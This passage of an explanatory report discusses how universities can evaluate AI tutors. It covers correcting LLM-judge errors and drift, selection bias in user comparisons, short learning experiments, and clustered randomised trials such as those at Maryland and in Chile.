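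Lee and colleagues at KAIST checked 300 of their classifier's labels for StudyChat replies by hand. The classifier recognised only 116 of the 175 replies that people labelled as complete solutions, and mistook 9 of the other 125 for solutions. Using the formula to correct for these errors raises the estimated share of complete solutions from 55% to about 81%.

That estimate assumes that the classifier makes errors at the same rates in the full dataset as in the sample, which the researchers did not draw purely at random. If we instead assume that the share of correct labels within each of the classifier's categories is the same in both, the corrected figure is about 66%. Under either assumption, the chatbot probably gave complete solutions more often than the published figure of 55%. The finding that over 95% of replies gave an explanation or a solution is more reliable, because most of the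 errors swapped these two labels.

Some judges are too inaccurate for their results to be corrected. With one tutor, the measure of assignment dependency that Kobler and colleagues tested must have wrongly flagged about 70% of the conversations that were not about assignments, even if it caught every one that was. It is harder to notice when a judge misses faults. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of commercial chatbots that carry out transactions, describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the known types of fault. A flag rate near zero from such a judge is almost no evidence of how many faults there are.

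Comparing two chatbots takes even more care. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a judge can be much better at spotting one system's errors than another's. Applying the same correction to both can then bias the comparison or even reverse its result. This is the main statistical reason to check the EduWild judge on both versions in the repair trial, since its calibration used only conversations with the original bots.

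### When the judge changes

A department that monitors a chatbot for several terms will probably have to change the model it uses as a judge, because companies update and withdraw models. Sunkavalli compared older and newer versions of several models on the same essays. All five version changes altered how severely the model marked, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. One model also became unavailable during the study. On a department's chart, a change in the judge's severity would look like a sudden improvement or decline in the chatbot's teaching.

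Staff should record the exact version of the judge and avoid changing it during a term. They can also keep an *anchor set*, a fixed group of conversations with human labels that the judge rescores at regular intervals. Because the conversations and labels stay the same, any lasting shift in the scores must come from the judge. In Sunkavalli's study, an anchor set of 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five changes, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100.

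*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested a more elaborate version of this idea on general text tasks, using statistical tests designed for continuous checking. The method identified an unannounced change of judge in all 60 simulated runs. The common alternative, which repeats an ordinary significance test whenever a new score arrives, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. A department without a statistician can reduce false alarms by checking the chart on fixed dates, perhaps monthly, instead of daily.

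If the anchor scores hold steady while the fault rate in new conversations rises, the judge is probably not causing the rise. The chatbot may have got worse, or students may be asking for different things because an exam is near. Staff can find out which by asking the chatbot the same test questions each month.

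## Class comparisons and short experiments on learning

A chatbot can follow its instructions perfectly without improving students' grasp of the subject, so a university also has to compare groups of students. The easiest comparisons use marks the university already has to compare students who used the chatbot with those who didn't, this year's class with last year's, or one section of a course with another.

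### Users against non-users

An evaluator can compare the exam marks of students who used the chatbot with those of students who did not, using only the marks and a list of users. But students decide whether to use it, and those who do may differ from the rest in ways that also affect their marks. Statisticians call the resulting error *selection bias*.

Suppose a course has 200 students, half of them keen and half less so. Keen students average 75 on the exam and the others average 60, whether or not they use the chatbot, so it doesn't affect anyone's mark. But keen students are more likely to try it.

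| Students | Used the chatbot | Average mark | Did not use it | Average mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | 70 | 75 | 30 | 75 |
| Less keen | 30 | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| **All** | **100** | **70.5** | **100** | **64.5** |

Users finish 6 points ahead, even though the chatbot had no effect. Comparing keen users only with keen non-users would remove this false gain, but universities don't record keenness, so evaluators usually use earlier grades instead. If 80% of the keen students and 20% of the others had good grades before the course, comparing students with similar grades would only reduce the false gain to about 4 points.

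The bias can also make a useful chatbot appear to lower marks if struggling students are the ones who use it.

*How the AI Tutor Drives Student Success*, a report by Macmillan Learning, which makes the tutor, has this problem on a large scale. The 1,231 students it covers, at 29 American colleges, chose for themselves when to use the tutor. The company reports higher exam and course grades among users, with the greatest benefit for those who used the tutor on 25% to 75% of their homework questions. The analysis adjusts for factors including high school grades, other homework scores and family background. Even so, students who ask for help on only some questions may simply be good at studying, and those who need help with every question are probably struggling.

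### This year's class against last year's

If every student gets the chatbot, a department can compare the whole class with the previous one, so students' choices about whether to use it don't bias the comparison. But other things also change between years. The Virginia Tech programming course, for example, allowed language models and introduced test retakes in the same semester, so either could have changed its marks.

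Averages from several earlier years show how much marks normally vary. If the class averaged 64, 68, 63 and 67 in the four years before the chatbot arrived, an average of 69 is not unusual. The department can also compare the course with a similar one that doesn't use the chatbot. If marks rise by 4 points in the course with the chatbot and by 3 points in the other, only 1 point of the rise could be due to the chatbot. Both comparisons work better if the department reuses some exam questions, because an easier exam can also raise marks.

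Last year's students already used their own AI tools, so comparing them with this year's class shows whether the university's chatbot is better than those tools. Departments often want to know this, but the comparison does not show the effect of using AI compared with no AI.

### One section against another

Two sections of a course that run in the same semester share an exam and often a teacher. *Allowing Generative AI in Class* (Rojas, Rong and Bloomfield, 2025) compared two sections of an antitrust economics course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Rojas taught both on the same days, with the same slides, homework and exams. The 29 students in the afternoon section could use AI if they disclosed it, and spent half of the first lecture learning how to use it well. The 28 in the morning section were not allowed to use AI and spent as long learning other ways to study. All students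 took their exams on paper, without notes or technology.

Students in the AI section scored 5.3 points higher on the first midterm, but they had also started with a higher average GPA (3.25, against 3.11 in the other section). Each additional GPA point was associated with almost 13 more points on the exam, so the GPA difference alone accounts for nearly 2 of the 5.3 points. After the researchers adjusted for other characteristics as well, the gap was 1.6 points and could easily have been due to chance. They found no effect on the second midterm or on final grades.

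UMass Amherst announced the result under the headline *One Class Used AI, One Didn't. Their Exam Scores Were the Same*, which claims too much. Without adjustment for earlier grades, two groups of this size give an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least about 0.75 SD, more than twice the gain that Li and colleagues found in their trial across 19 universities. After adjustment for GPA alone, the first midterm result was compatible with anything from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of nearly 9.

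Other results did favour the AI section. Its students scored higher on clicker questions during lectures, though not on worksheets or end-of-class exercises. They also reported studying for fewer hours outside class, so they may have learned as much in less time. They gave the course better ratings, including for the instructor's preparation, which should have been the same for both sections. Perhaps they liked being allowed to use AI and rated everything more generously. The afternoon lectures may also have been better, since Rojas had already given each one that morning. With only one section under each policy, nobody can separate the effect of the AI policy from that of the time of day.

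Chen, Dong and Ji (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and its influence on student engagement in higher education*, reduced this problem by using four courses at four Chinese universities, each with two sections taught by the same instructor. A coin toss decided which section got EduBot, a tutor that asks guiding questions and withholds the answer at first. The other section used a discussion forum run by teaching assistants. Over the semester, 555 students completed three surveys about their engagement, with answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

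Engagement rose in the EduBot sections and stayed roughly level in the others. By the end, the EduBot sections had gained 0.67 points more than the others for behaviour such as listening carefully, 0.55 more for *agentic engagement* (which includes asking questions and telling the teacher what would help), 0.48 more for mental effort, and 0.34 more for enjoyment and interest.

The researchers did not compare exam marks, so these results are not evidence that students learned more. Students also knew whether they had the new tool, which may have affected how they described themselves. A coin toss prevents a teacher from giving the tool to the better section, but with only four tosses, the groups could still differ by chance. If one section in each course happened to be livelier, EduBot would have a 1 in 16 chance of going to all four livelier sections. This is less of a worry here because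 the two groups reported almost equal engagement at the start.

Within the EduBot sections, students who used the tutor more were also more engaged at the end of the semester. Chen and colleagues rightly don't treat this as an effect of the tutor, because students chose how much to use it. Comparing students by how much they used a tool can easily bring selection bias back into a randomised study.

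A department with only two sections can learn more by giving each section the chatbot for a different unit. Suppose section A has it for unit 1 and scores 70 on the unit test, while section B scores 66. For unit 2 they swap, and B scores 70 while A scores 68. The section with the chatbot is ahead by 4 points and then by 2, so the estimated gain is the average, 3 points. Averaging cancels out section A's general advantage of 1 point. It does not correct for habits that students in section A carry over from the first unit, such as using an AI tool of their own.

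### A week later at Middlebury

Short experiments can't show what happens over a whole semester, but they let researchers assign AI at random, control study time and try different kinds of test. Contractor and Reyes did all three with 211 students at Middlebury College, as they report in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay of about 500 words. One group could use AI, including a ChatGPT account already open on the computer, while the other could use only ordinary sources such as Google and Wikipedia.

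Students then took a short test without any help. The AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 SD). About a week later, 205 of the 211 students returned to take another test and write another essay, this time all without AI. They had not expected a test, and hardly any had looked at the topic since. The AI group was still 3.9 points ahead (0.21 SD).

These differences are modest. Students with AI averaged about 0.4 more correct answers on both the five-question first test and the ten-question second test. Cheating may explain part of the first result, because students in the AI group broke the test rules more often. Leaving out those who admitted to it reduced the immediate gain to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so the delayed test gives cleaner evidence of learning, but its result is less certain statistically. If AI had no effect, chance would still produce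 a gap at least this large about 7% of the time.

A research assistant read the ChatGPT conversations and sorted AI users by what they had asked for. The table compares each group with the students who had no AI, in standard deviations.

| What students had AI do | Share of AI users | Test at once | Test a week later | Essay written with AI available | Essay a week later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
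| Explain and assist | 61% | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.09 | +0.23 |
| Both | 27% | +0.58 | +0.28 | +0.89 | +0.25 |
| Write for them | 9% | +0.29 | −0.24 | +1.50 | −0.14 |

Students who had AI write for them handed in by far the best essays, but a week later their advantage was gone. A teacher who marked only the first essay would have ranked the three groups in nearly the reverse of the correct order. However, students again chose how to use AI, so those who delegated the essay may have cared less about the topic from the start. Also, 9% of users is only six or seven people.

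Experiments that assign students to different ways of using the same tool avoid this problem. Contractor and Reyes found six, using methods such as tutoring prompts, written guidance and compulsory note-taking. In four of them, steering students towards using AI as a tutor raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. The other two found no clear gain. This is better evidence that the type of use matters, but it also suggests that instructions alone aren't always enough.

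Students who had AI gave good estimates of its effect on their own scores, but they expected their classmates to gain 11.2 percentage points, nearly three times the measured effect. Teachers should therefore be wary of asking students how much AI helps the class.

### Better code, weaker recall

An experiment at the University of New South Wales had a less encouraging result. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave beginners three short programming tasks in C. Some students could use ChatGPT, and others could use Google with its AI features turned off. Afterwards, all students answered ten questions about the tasks without seeing their code, and answered the same questions again 48 hours later.

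| Measure | With ChatGPT (29 students) | Without AI (26 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the programming tasks | 89% | 69% |
| Average time on the tasks | 16.4 minutes | 24.1 minutes |
| Recall at once | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Could accurately recall a line of their own code, at once | 48% | 85% |

The students with ChatGPT recalled less at the end of the session, and the gap hardly changed afterwards, so they had taken in less to begin with rather than forgotten faster. About half of them had pasted the instructions into ChatGPT and accepted its solution, while the rest wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT to check or debug it. The published results do not include a comparison of recall between these two subgroups.

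The quiz covered general programming concepts as well as details of the submitted solutions. Students can hardly be expected to remember a line that ChatGPT wrote, and few courses aim to teach them to memorise code. It would be more worrying if they could not write or change a similar program alone, and *(Im)Paired Programming* tested something closer to this.

In a 2026 study, 59 computer science students at two American colleges wrote programs with a chatbot or a coding agent, which does more of the work itself, and then had to extend those programs. The agents produced useful code at first, but students understood it less well and so found it harder to extend.

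### Fixed study time in Berlin

Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, tested whether students should have to read alone before asking a chatbot for help. The 334 students had exactly 25 minutes to study an excerpt from an economics textbook. One group had only the text, another also had an AI tutor throughout, and a third got the tutor after 10 minutes of reading. All then took a 25-question multiple-choice test without the text or the tutor.

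Students with a tutor scored 0.23 SD higher on average than those without. The gain was 0.34 SD with constant access and 0.13 SD with delayed access, although the researchers had predicted that delayed access would work best. The gain with delayed access was not statistically significant, and the difference between the two tutor groups just missed the usual threshold for significance.

Students with constant access to the tutor read for nearly six minutes on average before asking their first question, and then asked more as they went on. Those who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as they could. Fischer and colleagues suggest that the forced wait interrupted learning because students could not clear up a confusing point when they reached it.

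This is a reason to doubt fixed waiting times, but not to drop the common rule that students must attempt a problem before they get a hint, because reading a clear textbook for 10 minutes is different from trying to solve one. The test also came immediately after the study period, so nobody knows whether the gain lasted.

### When marks reward the expected answer

The value of a test without AI still depends on how it is marked, and a trial at Bocconi University shows how much a marking scheme can leave out. In *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*, Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026) asked 1,053 first-year students to recommend ways for the university's shop to reach more alumni. They randomly assigned whole classes to receive ChatGPT, a short training exercise in causal reasoning, both or neither. The exercise taught students to explain why an idea should work and when it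 would fail.

Trained markers scored each answer from 1 to 5 on how well it would raise awareness and use of the shop. ChatGPT raised the average score of about 2.1 by 0.86 points. The reasoning exercise did not raise scores and may have lowered them slightly.

The exercise did change the answers. Students who took it explained causes more often, and their ideas were more varied and less like other students'. Markers tended to give lower marks to answers that explained causes or differed from the usual ones. They were following the marking scheme, which gave no marks for originality. They also agreed with each other more about answers written with ChatGPT, so a department that checked only whether its markers agreed would not have noticed a problem.

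Clearer logic, more ideas and differences in writing style explained a little over half of the gain in marks for ChatGPT users. The rest apparently came from better recommendations. But students wrote these answers with ChatGPT open, and Asirvatham and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say whether anyone learned anything.

Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The company's summary, *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026), adds that students "weren't simply handing over their assignments to ChatGPT". That may be true of many students, but the trial did not track how they arrived at their answers.

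### Why the results differ

Contractor and Reyes collected estimates from 14 other experiments on AI and learning, and the average effect was a gain of 0.19 SD. The studies addressed different questions, so the average leaves out a good deal.

| Study | Task | Study time | Comparison group | Test without AI | Result for the AI group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor and Reyes | Learn a topic and write an essay | Up to 35 minutes, about equal in practice | Web search, no AI | Facts and concepts, a week later | +0.21 SD |
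| Fischer and colleagues | Study a textbook excerpt | 25 minutes for everyone | Textbook only | Multiple choice, at once | +0.23 SD |
| Bergh and Vassar | Write three short programs | Up to 30 minutes, shorter with AI | Web search, no AI | Recall of the tasks and code, after 48 hours | −0.77 SD |
| Rojas and colleagues | A semester of economics | Up to the students | Same course, AI banned | Paper exams | No detectable difference |

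Study time may explain much of the contrast. In Berlin and at Middlebury, AI could not shorten the session by much, so students who saved time on one activity spent it on another. At Middlebury, they spent less time writing and more time reading and searching. The programmers in Sydney could stop when they had finished, and those with ChatGPT stopped almost eight minutes sooner. On the quiz after 48 hours, they scored slightly more per minute of work than the others (2.4 percentage points against 2.2). This crude calculation does not show that they would have caught up if they had stayed longer, because they had already submitted working code and might have spent the extra minutes on something else.

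A university should choose between fixed and free study time according to how students will use the chatbot. Fixed time suits a supervised lab session. Free time suits homework, which is closer to the Sydney experiment because students can stop when they finish. Contractor and Reyes describe a study of Chinese secondary students in which the harm from AI was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who took as long as other students scored just as well.

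The task matters because AI can do more of some exercises than others. ChatGPT could complete the beginners' programming tasks outright, leaving them little to practise. A student reading about gene editing still has something to learn after asking for an explanation. Even in programming, though, AI does not always reduce learning. *It's Complicated* (2026) describes an experiment with 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 in which an AI code generator improved their work during practice but made no significant difference to their results on later tests.

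How much a chatbot appears to help depends on what the *comparison group* can use instead. Students in Berlin who had no tutor could only read and could not take notes, so the tutor was compared with something weaker than ordinary study. The comparison for the EduBot sections was a forum with teaching assistants. Some students in Sydney typed questions into Google as if it were a chatbot and got little help, which probably lowered their scores on the tasks.

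Finally, the type of test can determine the result. A student may recognise the right answer in a multiple-choice question without being able to write a paragraph about it, or may forget a line of code but remember how the program works. Readers should therefore look at the test questions before comparing two effect sizes.

### Matching test items to learning objectives

A department can avoid much of this confusion by starting from what students should be able to do without help. For each learning objective, it needs some questions that students answer soon after practising with the chatbot and some that they answer at least a week later. An introductory programming course might use these:

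| Learning objective | Question soon after practice | Question a week or more later |
|---|---|---|
| Write a function that handles unusual input | Write a function similar to the one in the exercise | Change an unfamiliar function so that it can handle an empty list |
| Explain what a program does | Predict the output of a short program | Explain why a new program gives the wrong output |
| Test code for errors | Choose three inputs that would reveal a mistake | Write tests for a program from a different topic |

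None of the questions repeats the exercise, because a student could remember the chatbot's solution without understanding it. The delayed questions also use new situations, so they test *transfer*, the ability to apply knowledge to an unfamiliar problem. The table does not include remembering a line of submitted code because that is not an objective of the course.

If a later test uses new questions, they may be harder than the original ones. To measure forgetting fairly, teachers can write two versions of each question at the same level. Half the students get version A first and version B later, and the other half get them in the opposite order. Any difference in difficulty between the versions then cancels out on average.

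Each objective needs several questions. With only one, a lucky guess or a confusing word can decide the result, and even on a five-question test each answer is worth 20 percentage points. Testing three objectives well is better than testing ten with one question each.

Students should take both tests under supervision, preferably on paper. At Middlebury, 97% came back for the second session, partly because students who attended both earned $50 instead of $5. Far fewer will take an optional quiz in a lecture, and keener students are more likely to take it, which brings back selection bias. It helps to make the delayed test a small part of the course grade and to report how many students in each group missed it. But a graded test gives students a reason to revise, so teachers should not announce its date or topic.

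One week is convenient but short. *It's Complicated* cites a review of AI personalisation in computing courses, which found that most studies lasted a single semester. There is therefore little evidence on what students retain after that. A department can repeat a few of the questions in the first week of the next course, when the teacher needs to know what students remember anyway.

Some objectives need different marking or a different test. If a course aims to have students produce original ideas, the marking scheme needs a separate score for originality. If it aims to teach them to work well with AI, they need a task that allows AI use, and the department should report that score separately from scores for unaided work.

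Results for each objective are also more useful than a total. Suppose students with the chatbot do 8 points better at explaining programs but no better at writing them. The total would show a small gain, but from the separate scores the teacher would know to have the chatbot ask students for more code and supply less of its own.

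## Randomised trials of AI tutors in running courses

A randomised trial in a running course combines the random assignment of a short experiment with the length and real stakes of a semester. Researchers choose at random which students get the tutor, and those students use it or ignore it as they normally would.

Giving a tutor to some students and not others can be fair, though teachers may object. Until someone has tested the tutor, nobody knows whether the others are missing anything. Few universities can launch a tool in every course at once, and choosing the first courses by lottery is at least as fair as asking for volunteers. Some trial designs also let every student have the tool.

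### Fair ways to randomise

The simplest design randomly assigns whole sections or instructors to teach with or without the tutor, which suits a tool built into a course website. But students in the sections without it miss out for a term, and the trial needs many instructors.

In a staggered-start trial, every class gets the tool, but the starting time is assigned at random. Li and colleagues grouped their classes by subject and level, then randomly chose which classes in each group would start immediately and which would start a term later. The comparison lasts only until the later classes start, so this design cannot measure the tool's effects over several years.

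*Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025) describes a trial in a course on mathematical proof, where one group of students got an AI tutor two homework assignments before the other. The group with the tutor averaged 99.6% on those assignments, against 96.6% for the students still waiting, but the two groups' scores on the next midterm did not differ significantly. A department that looked only at homework scores would probably have judged the tutor a success.

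Groups can also swap conditions during a trial. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), researchers randomly gave 11 teaching assistants a feedback tool with or without AI suggestions, then switched them for the second writing assignment. An optional quiz measured what students learned from revising. Students in the AI group took it slightly less often both times (71% against 78%, then 84% against 91%). Neither gap was statistically significant, but making a quiz optional can undo some of the benefit of random assignment. *AI Tutor and Student Outcomes* (Affonso Peyre, 2025) is a registered trial that varies access to the tutor by topic within an economics course.

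In an encouragement design, such as the one Gallegos used in Chile, everyone has access to the tool from the start and a randomly chosen group receives messages about it. Messages change the behaviour of only some students, so detecting an effect on marks requires a large trial.

To avoid denying any student a tutor, a university can also give everyone one and randomise which version each student gets. The result shows only which version is better, not whether either is better than no tutor.

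### A tutor tested before its launch

The University of Maryland built a chatbot, the Virtual Study Assistant, and first tried it in a few dozen classes. An official who ran the pilot called the anecdotal reports "pretty good" (University of Maryland, *Participants Sought for Campus Study of AI Classroom Support*). The provost, Jennifer King Rice, still asked for a study before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*).

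*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports on a trial that ran in autumn 2025 with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. The AI tutor ran on GPT-4o and used retrieval-augmented generation to answer from materials that each instructor selected. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses into blocks and randomised within each block, so that, for example, most of the mathematics instructors could not end up in one group by chance. Fifteen instructors added the tutor to their course websites, and the other 15 taught without it.

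| Outcome | Effect among sections of the same course | Effect across all courses |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade | −0.37 SD | −0.29 SD |
| Recorded participation online | −0.90 SD | Similar |
| Days active on the course website | −0.51 SD | Similar |
| Pages viewed | −0.37 SD | Similar |

Recorded participation includes discussion posts, quizzes and submitted assignments. Students may view fewer pages because they ask the assistant for a deadline instead of looking it up, but that would not explain fewer submissions.

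The estimated loss in final grades was more than twice as large for first-generation students, whose parents did not go to college, as for other students. This ratio is very uncertain because both estimates are uncertain, and the researchers found little evidence of different effects in other groups. When a study compares several groups, one can easily stand out by chance. Universities planning a similar launch should still check for this difference.

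About 73.8% of students' requests to the assistant were for information, explanations or solutions, 11.3% were for practice or test preparation, and only 0.7% were for feedback on their own work. The first category is too broad to measure how often students just asked for answers.

In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) highlights other details from the full paper. Only about 15% of students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those had a single session. Most use came from one or two science courses. Instructors could switch the assistant to a mode that guides students towards an answer, but only two had it on at the end of the term, so the trial provides little evidence about scaffolding.

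### Why 2,379 students count as about 480

The Maryland trial included 2,379 students, but it randomised their 30 instructors rather than individual students. An instructor who marks strictly or explains things badly affects the whole class, so students in the same class tend to have similar results. Each additional student from that class therefore adds less information than a student from a new class would.

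Statisticians measure this similarity with the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in marks that lies between classes rather than between students in the same class. The number of independent students that would carry the same information is:

effective number = students / (1 + (students per class − 1) × correlation)

The trial had about 79 students per instructor. If we assume a fairly modest correlation of 0.05 between the outcomes of students with the same instructor, the effective sample size is 2,379 / (1 + 78.3 × 0.05), or about 480.

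A trial with two equal groups has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 5.6 SD divided by the square root of the effective number of students. This would be 0.11 SD for 2,379 independent students, but it is about 0.25 SD for an effective number of 480. Doubling the number of students per instructor would lower the detectable effect only to about 0.24 SD, whereas doubling the number of instructors would lower it to about 0.18 SD. Comparing instructors within blocks and adjusting for students' earlier grades can also improve precision, while having only 30 instructors slightly reduces it.

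The grade estimates are close to this limit. Liu and colleagues at Maryland report an effect of 0.29 SD across all courses with P < 0.10, which misses the usual 5% threshold. If the P value was between 0.05 and 0.10, the data are compatible with effects ranging from a loss of about 0.6 SD to no effect or a very small gain. Comparisons between sections of the same course are fairer and give clearer evidence, but they involve fewer instructors. The abstract of the October 2026 working paper, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, mentions only the larger estimate of 0.37 SD.

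The fall in participation is larger but may be no more certain. Instructors decide how many quizzes and discussions to put online, so classes probably differ much more in participation than in marks. If the correlation in participation between students in the same class were 0.5, the trial would be only as informative as one with about 60 independent students, and it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.7 SD or more. A drop of 0.90 SD would still be notable, but a few treated instructors who happened to set less online work could explain much of it.

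The number of instructors who took part also needs explaining. The paper reports 30 instructors and 2,379 students, but *AI, AI Everywhere, and Not a Chance to Think* (Clark, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract by members of the project, mentions over 40 instructors and 3,000 students. There may be a harmless reason, such as some instructors having no suitable match. But if some withdrew after learning which group they were in, the remaining groups may no longer have been comparable.

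### Did students know less or hand in less?

Final grades combine exams with coursework and sometimes participation, so they can fall even if students know just as much. Suppose coursework counts for 40% of the grade and students average 90% on the work they submit. If the share they submit falls from 95% to 85%, the average final grade drops by 0.10 × 90 × 0.40, or 3.6 points. If the standard deviation of final grades is 10 points, this drop is 0.36 SD, about as large as the Maryland estimate.

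Estimated effects on homework scores were null or negative, but these scores are an imperfect measure of learning because a missing assignment often counts as zero. Scores from a supervised exam would be much more informative, as would average marks for submitted work only. Some instructors may also grade on a curve, adjusting marks to give each class a similar average, which could hide a real effect on learning.

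Low use of the assistant makes the result harder to explain. If the whole 0.29 SD loss came from the 15% who used it, each of them would have had to lose about 1.9 SD, or 19 points in the example above, which is hard to believe when so many opened it only once. Either access affected students who never used the assistant, or the estimate reflects something else. *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* (L O L G O P, 2026), a blog post summarising the full paper, reports that grades were also lower among non-users.

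There are several ways this could happen:

- An official assistant may have suggested to students that AI was acceptable, so they used ChatGPT more for their coursework. Students in both groups had other AI tools, as Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, reports.
- Instructors with the assistant may have changed their own teaching, perhaps by posting less or answering fewer questions online.
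- The 15 instructors with the assistant may have been stricter markers, or set less online work, before the trial began.

Users were more likely than non-users in the same classes to say that they asked their instructor fewer questions, but they had chosen to use the assistant, so this does not explain the lower grades of the class as a whole. Bartanen argues that one could reasonably dismiss the findings, because such large effects are implausible when so few students used the tool. This goes slightly too far, because the study randomised the launch, which can change a class in ways that usage records do not capture. But a chance difference between two groups of 15 instructors is at least as plausible as either of the other explanations. The trial is decent evidence that adding this assistant, with its default settings, did not raise grades much, but weak evidence that it reduced learning.

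Rice told Palmer that the study had produced no clear findings, and the university has held off on a wider release. That seems sensible because few students chose to use the tool. The Maryland team originally planned to follow students for longer to see whether they stayed in their major, which could show whether the lower grades had lasting consequences.

### Comparing each class with its own past

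One way to account for strict and lenient instructors is to compare how much each group's results have changed since before the trial. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, cancels out any lasting difference between the two groups.

Li and colleagues' trial of instructor-designed AI covered 55 classes and 7,200 students at 19 universities. Their analysis also included results from 67 earlier class-terms (one class in one term). They used uncurved scores from exams taken without AI, so neither missing homework nor grading on a curve could produce the result. They estimated a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.59, so the true effect could be negligible or very large.

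Clustering made that interval much wider. The *standard error*, which describes how much an estimate would typically vary by chance, was 0.13 SD. With several thousand independent students, it would have been about 0.03 SD. A trial with a standard error of 0.13 SD can reliably detect only effects of about 0.36 SD or more. When the true effect is smaller, statistically significant results tend to be overestimates, so a university should probably expect a gain smaller than 0.32 SD.

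Li and colleagues excluded classes whose instructor, curriculum or assessments changed meaningfully during the study. They set this rule in advance, and it is needed for a fair comparison with the past. It could still bias the results if having AI led some instructors to redesign their exams, because those classes would be excluded only from the group with AI.

The two trials point in opposite directions, plausibly because the instructors designed their tutors differently. Most instructors in the larger trial required students to attempt problems before getting an answer, while nearly all the Maryland instructors ended the term with an assistant that answered directly. But the trials also differed in their subjects, outcomes and methods, and Li and colleagues say their own trial was too small to show which designs worked best. A trial that randomly assigned instructors either to design their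 own tutor or to use a standard one would test this explanation directly.

### From the offer to exposure in Chile

Gallegos randomised individual students instead of whole sections. Before each of the two trials, he grouped the 384 students in the econometrics course by section, gender and type of high school, and randomised within each group. Each analysis includes about 300 students. With this design, the similarity of students within a section reduces precision only slightly. If Gallegos had randomised the seven sections, the same sample would have been equivalent to about 97 independent students, and the smallest detectable effect would have been nearly 0.6 SD.

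The encouragement emails increased use of the assistant but had no detectable effect on midterm scores. The later emails, on how to study with it, raised final exam grades by 0.218 SD and the share of students who passed the exam from 65% to about 78%. These are intention-to-treat effects of sending the emails.

A teacher may also want to know what the advice did for students who received it. Almost everyone in the email group (92%) reported getting the advice, either from the emails or from a classmate, but so did about a third of the control group. After adjustment for students' characteristics, the emails raised exposure by 58.3 percentage points. If they affected grades only by exposing more students to the advice, the whole gain must have come from those 58.3%:

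effect of exposure = effect of the offer / change in exposure = 0.218 / 0.583 = 0.37 SD

Gallegos reports 0.39 SD, which is slightly higher, presumably because the statistical models made slightly different adjustments. The figure applies only to students who got the advice because of the emails, not to those who would have found it anyway or those who ignored it.

This method keeps the benefit of random assignment, whereas comparing heavy users with everyone else does not. In a trial of an AI tutor for school science, *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), the estimated benefit grew when the researchers counted only students who had answered at least 10, 20 or 30 questions. They warn that these students may simply have been more motivated. In *One Click Away*, a two-year trial of Khan Academy's AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools, assigning students to use the tutor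 raised mathematics scores by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, and the implied effect of a full year of active use was 0.14 SD.

The division can mislead in two ways. First, exposure may be hard to measure. In Chile, about 17% of the control group said they had received the emails, although none were sent to them. Some may have seen a forwarded copy, but others probably misremembered. If none of these students saw the advice, the emails raised exposure by about 75 percentage points, and the effect of exposure was 0.29 SD rather than 0.37.

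The second is that the offer may have affected grades other than through use of the assistant. The course coordinators sent the emails in the last two days before the exam, and the suggested prompts named topics such as the Gauss–Markov assumptions and the probit and logit models. Students could have taken these as hints about what to revise without opening the assistant. Gallegos notes that the emails introduced no new course content and describes the result as the effect of the whole guidance package. To separate the effect of the hints from that of the advice about AI, the university could send the control group an email with the same topics but no such advice.

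The same problem rules out the calculation for Maryland. Dividing the loss by the share of users assumes that access harmed only users, which is in doubt.

### How different were the two Chilean results?

The guidance emails raised use of the assistant by 11 percentage points, about as much as the encouragement emails did, but only the guidance emails produced a detectable gain in grades. This supports Gallegos's emphasis on guidance over adoption more strongly than the headline figures do.

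However, the estimated effect of encouragement was imprecise, at 0.05 SD with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.28, which includes the estimated gain from the guidance emails. Chance alone could easily produce the difference of about 0.17 SD between the two estimates. The final exam also mattered more to students than the midterm, so they may have paid more attention to any advice before it. A direct test would send encouragement to one randomly chosen group and guidance to another before the same exam.

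Gallegos registered the first trial before it began, as *Teaching Econometrics with AI* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), with the midterm as the main outcome. He added the second trial, on guidance, after the midterm. Changing a study partway through gives a researcher more freedom to emphasise whatever worked, though the final exam grade was an obvious outcome to choose. In the registration, he planned for 385 students and a smallest detectable effect of about 0.3 SD, which is larger than the gain found in the second trial.

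The guidance emails cost almost nothing, so a university can try them without being certain that they work. It would make sense to randomise them again in another, larger course, and to have the software record use instead of relying on students' memories.

### When advice reaches the other group

Students talk to each other, so treating one group can also affect the other, which is called a *spillover*. In Chile, 17% of students in the control group said that a classmate had passed on the guidance. If it helped them by the lower estimate above, 0.29 SD, it raised the control group's average by about 0.17 × 0.29, or 0.05 SD. The trial would then slightly understate what the university gained compared with sending no guidance.

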